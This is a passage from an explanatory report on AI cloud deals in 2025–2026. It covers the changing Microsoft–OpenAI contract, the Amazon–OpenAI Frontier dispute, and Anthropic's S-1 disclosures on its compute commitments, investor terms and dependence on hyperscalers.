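The trouble with Microsoft was over the sales right. Amazon and OpenAI planned to offer two products together. One was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run teams of AI agents. AWS would be the only outside cloud company to sell it. The other was a "stateful runtime environment" on Bedrock, Amazon's model catalog. A stateful system keeps the conversation, files and unfinished work between requests, which suits agents working on long tasks. With a stateless API, the customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation with every request.

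In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure remained the only cloud for stateless access to its models, including requests that arose from its work with Amazon. Frontier would also stay on Azure, so Amazon could sell it but not host it. The statement did not settle whether the stateful product could run on AWS. An agent that keeps its own memory still has to call a model at each step, and Microsoft could argue that each call was ordinary API use.

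By March, Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft executives reportedly believed that the plan to offer Frontier through AWS was technically unworkable and broke at least the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. Amazon and OpenAI said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract, according to *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026).

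Microsoft had a reasonable case on hosting, since the October agreement reserved jointly developed API products for Azure. Its objection to the partnership as a whole was weaker, because Microsoft had said in the joint statement that the contract had always allowed such collaborations. Microsoft took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm that follows the company. Microsoft and OpenAI changed the contract within six weeks of the Financial Times report.

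### April 2026: OpenAI can sell on any cloud

OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company under an amendment it announced on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft remains its "primary" cloud partner, and new products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI did not specify how long that head start lasts. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors.

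Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of revenue when it resells OpenAI's products, in exchange for losing its exclusive right to sell the models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030. The rate remains 20%, up to an undisclosed total, according to the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. On $50 billion of revenue, OpenAI would owe $10 billion, unless it had already reached the cap.

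The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress, so OpenAI cannot end them early by reaching AGI. Microsoft gave up the possibility of unlimited payments and got more predictable income. It can also profit when its rivals sell OpenAI's models. According to the February joint statement, the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, and the April announcement mentioned no change to this.

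| Microsoft's rights | From January 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | First refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but a further $250 billion order | "Primary" cloud partner |
| Selling the models | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with Azure first |
| Using the technology | License through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, with models and products licensed through 2032 | Non-exclusive license through 2032 |
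| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Through 2030 | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, capped |

The companies had announced no further amendment by early December 2026.

### How much OpenAI and Microsoft still depend on each other

OpenAI's business with Microsoft kept growing as the contract loosened. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, about twice the $11.9 billion it had by then paid into OpenAI since 2019. In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). No single customer had accounted for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026.

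Most of the $24.1 billion was probably for computing. At 20%, revenue-share payments would have made up half of it only if OpenAI's revenue that year had been about $60 billion, more than four times its revenue for calendar 2025.

OpenAI was free to get new capacity elsewhere from October 2025, but physical capacity takes longer to change than a contract. A data center can take years to plan and build, and Amazon did not expect to start delivering Trainium4, one of the two chips in the AWS deal, until 2027. The $100 billion expansion with AWS averages $12.5 billion a year, not much more than Microsoft received from OpenAI in a single quarter. The new suppliers may take a larger share of OpenAI's spending later.

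OpenAI has committed to spend $138 billion with AWS and, in the October agreement alone, $250 billion with Microsoft. Stargate's $500 billion was a construction plan with several investors, not an amount that OpenAI owed Oracle, so it can't be added to these commitments.

Microsoft also depends heavily on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an estimate that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* gives the figures behind the estimate, which compares the $24.1 billion with AI sales that were running at $37 billion a year in early 2026. The ratio is 65%, but Microsoft's AI sales were growing, so the total for the whole fiscal year was probably below $37 billion and OpenAI's share above 65%. Around 70% is plausible, though Microsoft has not published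 the full-year figure that would confirm it.

OpenAI's part of Microsoft's backlog is also large. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion at the end of December 2025, up 110% in a year. If that included the whole $250 billion order, the order made up 40% of the backlog and about three-quarters of the year's increase. Microsoft reported a backlog of $627 billion for March 2026 and $678 billion for June. Even if all $24.1 billion of the fiscal year's revenue had come out of the new order, about $226 billion would have remained, a third of the June total. This assumes that the April amendment left the order intact. The backlog grew in the quarter after the amendment, which gives no sign of a large cut.

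Microsoft will make those sales only if OpenAI can pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months of billing at the year's average rate. Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with some lasting up to 20 years. Not all of that space is for OpenAI, but a customer this large would be hard to replace quickly. If OpenAI bought much less than it promised, Microsoft would have unused servers, and smaller developers might find capacity easier to get.

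OpenAI's freedom to choose other suppliers has helped those developers less. Amazon and Oracle were already among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI can now use their offers to bargain with Microsoft, but a start-up looking for servers still faces largely the same owners, and they have promised much of their future capacity to OpenAI. Stargate could widen ownership somewhat, since SoftBank, MGX and OpenAI were among its first shareholders, but it plans to build its capacity for OpenAI too.

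## How Anthropic's commitments to three clouds grew, 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic was signing larger contracts with three cloud companies while OpenAI was loosening its tie to one. Anthropic already rented computing power from Amazon and Google, and in October 2025 it announced that it would greatly expand its use of Google's TPUs. On November 18, 2025, it added Microsoft, which was already an investor in OpenAI. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services.

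Anthropic's cloud commitments rose sharply in the spring of 2026. In April it committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. That averages more than $10 billion a year, up from $0.8 billion a year under its first commitment to Amazon. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and offered up to $20 billion more. Google had signed investment and cloud agreements with Anthropic in March, and the two companies reached a TPU agreement with the chip company Broadcom in April. Anthropic needed more capacity quickly because its annualized revenue had more than tripled in under four months, to over $30 billion, and its service had become less reliable at peak hours.

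Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). US companies must publish a registration statement, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, amended it several times in November, and issued a final prospectus on the day of the listing. These documents contain far more about its cloud contracts than the FTC had been allowed to publish.

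### What Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Some of the figures changed from one version of the filing to the next.

| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the October 26 filing | About $114.5 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Minimum in the November 2 amendment | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Minimum in the November 19 prospectus | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion | $47.2 billion |
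| Term, as of November 2 | April 2026 to July 2033 | May 2026 to April 2036 | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Yearly average, as of November 2 | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it bought only $80 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it could owe Amazon another $30 billion.

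Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic can also cancel blocks of Azure capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. That right could soon be useful, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the AI capacity it rents from other companies was running late, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

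None of the contracts is known to require Anthropic to buy from only one cloud, but a large minimum spending commitment still discourages it from using others. Until Anthropic reaches its minimum with AWS, using more AWS capacity costs it nothing extra, so a rival would have to offer its servers for free to win that work. Above the minimum, rivals can compete on price. The three minimums together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's compute spending had already reached an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimums leave room for other suppliers as long as Anthropic keeps growing.

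The announced figures only roughly match those in the filings. The Amazon commitment, announced as "more than $100 billion", is $110.0 billion in the filings. The Microsoft minimum is more than 50% above the $30 billion announced in 2025, presumably because the companies added capacity later. An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, far above the minimum in the S-1. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, some of it from Google, but leaves that estimate out of its table of commitments. The $200 billion may have included part of it, though Zinner could not establish whether the two figures covered the same agreements.

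### What the investors put in, and on what conditions

According to EconoTimes, Amazon's quarterly report shows that it invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes by the end of 2025 and $10 billion through preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, and that it can still provide $15 billion. The $33 billion total matches the sum of the $8 billion, $5 billion and up to $20 billion in the April announcement.

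The last $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as the partnership reaches milestones for computing capacity. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet, but Cape Fear Advisors, which relied on Amazon's own report, wrote that Amazon meets them by delivering compute. Cape Fear's reading makes more sense, since Amazon is building the data centers. If it is right, Amazon provides cash at about the time it delivers servers that Anthropic has to pay for. The offer expires thirty months after the listing, in May 2029.

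Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under the March agreement and promised further financing through December 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can defer the financing. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts but wrote that it had historically exceeded them.

The size of Google's promise is less clear. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) put the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, while Zinner found in the S-1 that $20 billion was available. Google probably drew on the $30 billion for a second purchase of about $10 billion in the spring, as Amazon did with its own facility. That would explain both the gap and why *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted $23 billion of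 Google investment before the listing: about $3 billion by early 2025 and two purchases of $10 billion. Google then bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing, which reduced the remaining financing to about $10 billion.

Amazon's older notes give it an unusual form of security. In October Anthropic still owed $6.2 billion on them, without interest. If a note matures without converting to shares, Amazon can take repayment in cash or subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon collects payments from customers who buy Claude through AWS and passes them to Anthropic after taking a fee. It may therefore be able to recover a loan by keeping some of those payments, whereas an ordinary lender would have to wait for Anthropic to pay, or sue.

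Amazon is unlikely to want repayment, though, because the notes convert to Anthropic shares at about $3.37 each, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the $6.2 billion of notes could become 1.84 billion shares worth $152.8 billion.

Most of the notes have not converted, because the contract limits Amazon to 12% of Anthropic (Google's limit is 14.99%). Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported a projected stake above Amazon's limit, and the final prospectus put it at 14.6%. Amazon did not waive the cap, so the contract must measure ownership differently from these published figures.

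Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding, but only 10.7% of the 18.1 billion that would exist if Anthropic issued every share it has promised to employees, noteholders and others. They would be 12% of about 16.1 billion. A cap that counts only some of the promised shares would therefore be consistent with both the 14.6% and 12% figures, but this is an inference, and the share counts don't show which shares the cap includes.

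The caps do little to protect Anthropic's independence, because each investor can waive its own. If Amazon waived its cap and converted everything, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic. The voting structure protects Anthropic more, because Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes and a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the voting power on most matters.

### Whether the money is circular

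In the first half of 2025, much of what Anthropic paid the cloud companies could fairly be called "circular spending", to use FTC staff's term. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, so investors or lenders had to cover at least half of the bill.

It fits much less well now. Amazon had invested $13 billion after the April deal and $18 billion by the end of June, or 12% and 16% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on AWS. Even the full $33 billion would cover only 30%. These percentages slightly understate how much Amazon's money helps in the early years, because it arrives early and the bills are spread over ten years. The $10 billion that Amazon invested in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly enough to pay for the first year at the average rate.

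Anthropic's sales are better evidence, because its revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It therefore cannot have sent much of its investors' money back to them.

Compute costs rose from about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, because they grew by 77% while revenue grew by 47%.

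Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom is more circular than anything it has with Amazon. Broadcom leases AI hardware to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, compounded quarterly, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56. This lets Anthropic use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them, but a third of the rent could become debt to Broadcom.

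Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $0.5 billion. They paid $83 a share, the same as everyone else, so it is hard to argue that they set an artificial price. But unlike a pension fund, they had an added reason to buy, since Anthropic will spend part of the money on their products.

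### What happens if demand falls

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its cloud commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

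Anthropic's own obligations are many times larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites the November 10 amendment, under which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, so its sales would have to grow by more than 70% to cover these commitments alone.

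Dario Amodei addressed this worry at a conference in December 2025. He said Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that if it orders too little, customers will go to competitors. To make sure it can still pay if sales are weak, he said, Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. The rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind it. Anthropic also signed its Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI contracts after he described it.

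The near-term risk is small. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed for the next twelve months. Cirrone and Chu (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the money from the listing alone would cover the first year of compute costs. The risk is greater later in the decade, when the yearly bills are larger. Google's conditions would make a slump worse, because Google could withhold its remaining money when revenue fell short and Anthropic needed it most.

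The cloud companies would also lose. Amazon's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion AWS backlog at the end of September, or slightly less after subtracting what Anthropic had already spent. If the backlog also includes all of OpenAI's $138 billion, the two labs account for about 43% of it. Amazon has even more at stake as an investor. It carried its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon would probably rather renegotiate a contract than bankrupt a company it partly owns, and it could ask for something in return.

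### How much Anthropic can choose

As of November 2, Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds totaled $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion it had committed to spend on compute and infrastructure. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across different clouds, which makes it easier to move work when one supplier raises its prices or runs short.

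The largest new supplier is SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that develops the Grok models. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from it through 2029. At full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December, it would pay $3.1 billion a month. That is $37 billion a year, more than the combined average of the three hyperscalers' minimums. SpaceXAI is an alternative to Google, Amazon and Microsoft because they supply neither its data centers nor its chips.

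SpaceXAI's capacity is also less secure than Amazon's or Google's, because either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic can leave without paying the full $120.5 billion, but SpaceXAI can also take the capacity back for Grok. Amazon and Google cannot easily do that, so their contracts may give Anthropic its safest supply, though they also bind it most tightly.

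Broadcom's leases reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google's cloud, but not on Google's chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described June 2026 press reports of a roughly $36 billion debt deal to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom backing part of the debt. Google cannot reassign chips in someone else's data center to another customer, but Anthropic still needs Google to design the next generation.

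The same limit applies to Anthropic Direct, the company's program for its own data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that outside partners will find the sites and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computers inside. Anthropic expects the program to take a growing share of its compute spending. Forlini counts the $125.2 billion of rent as part of the program, so at least the first stage appears to run largely on TPUs. Anthropic could fill later sites with chips that no hyperscaler designed, under a supply agreement it signed with AMD in July.

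Anthropic looks more dependent on hyperscalers if chips are counted as well as clouds. Adding Broadcom's rent to the three cloud minimums raises the share from 31% to about 45%, if the $895.4 billion includes the whole lease. Adding the estimated TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031 raises it to just over half. About half of Anthropic's planned spending therefore seems to rely on a hyperscaler's servers or chip designs, though these figures are rough because some of the agreements may overlap.

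Anthropic also needs the hyperscalers to sell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 48% in the first half, which implies about 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic may be finding more customers on its own. The marketplaces charge fees and let the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices, one of the concerns FTC staff had raised.

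Bargaining power also depends on how much each side needs the other. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each Anthropic contract with the supplier's revenue. The contracts equal 1.5% of revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Alphabet. The figure is 39% at Akamai, a smaller cloud company with an $11.6 billion contract over seven years, and about 23 times revenue at Nscale, a young data center company. Anthropic can press its small suppliers hard, and its orders may help them grow into competitors to the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers could replace Anthropic's payments far more easily, though Amazon and Google would still have to worry about their shares in Anthropic.

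In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If servers run short again, each will have to divide them among its own AI products, the two labs and its other customers.
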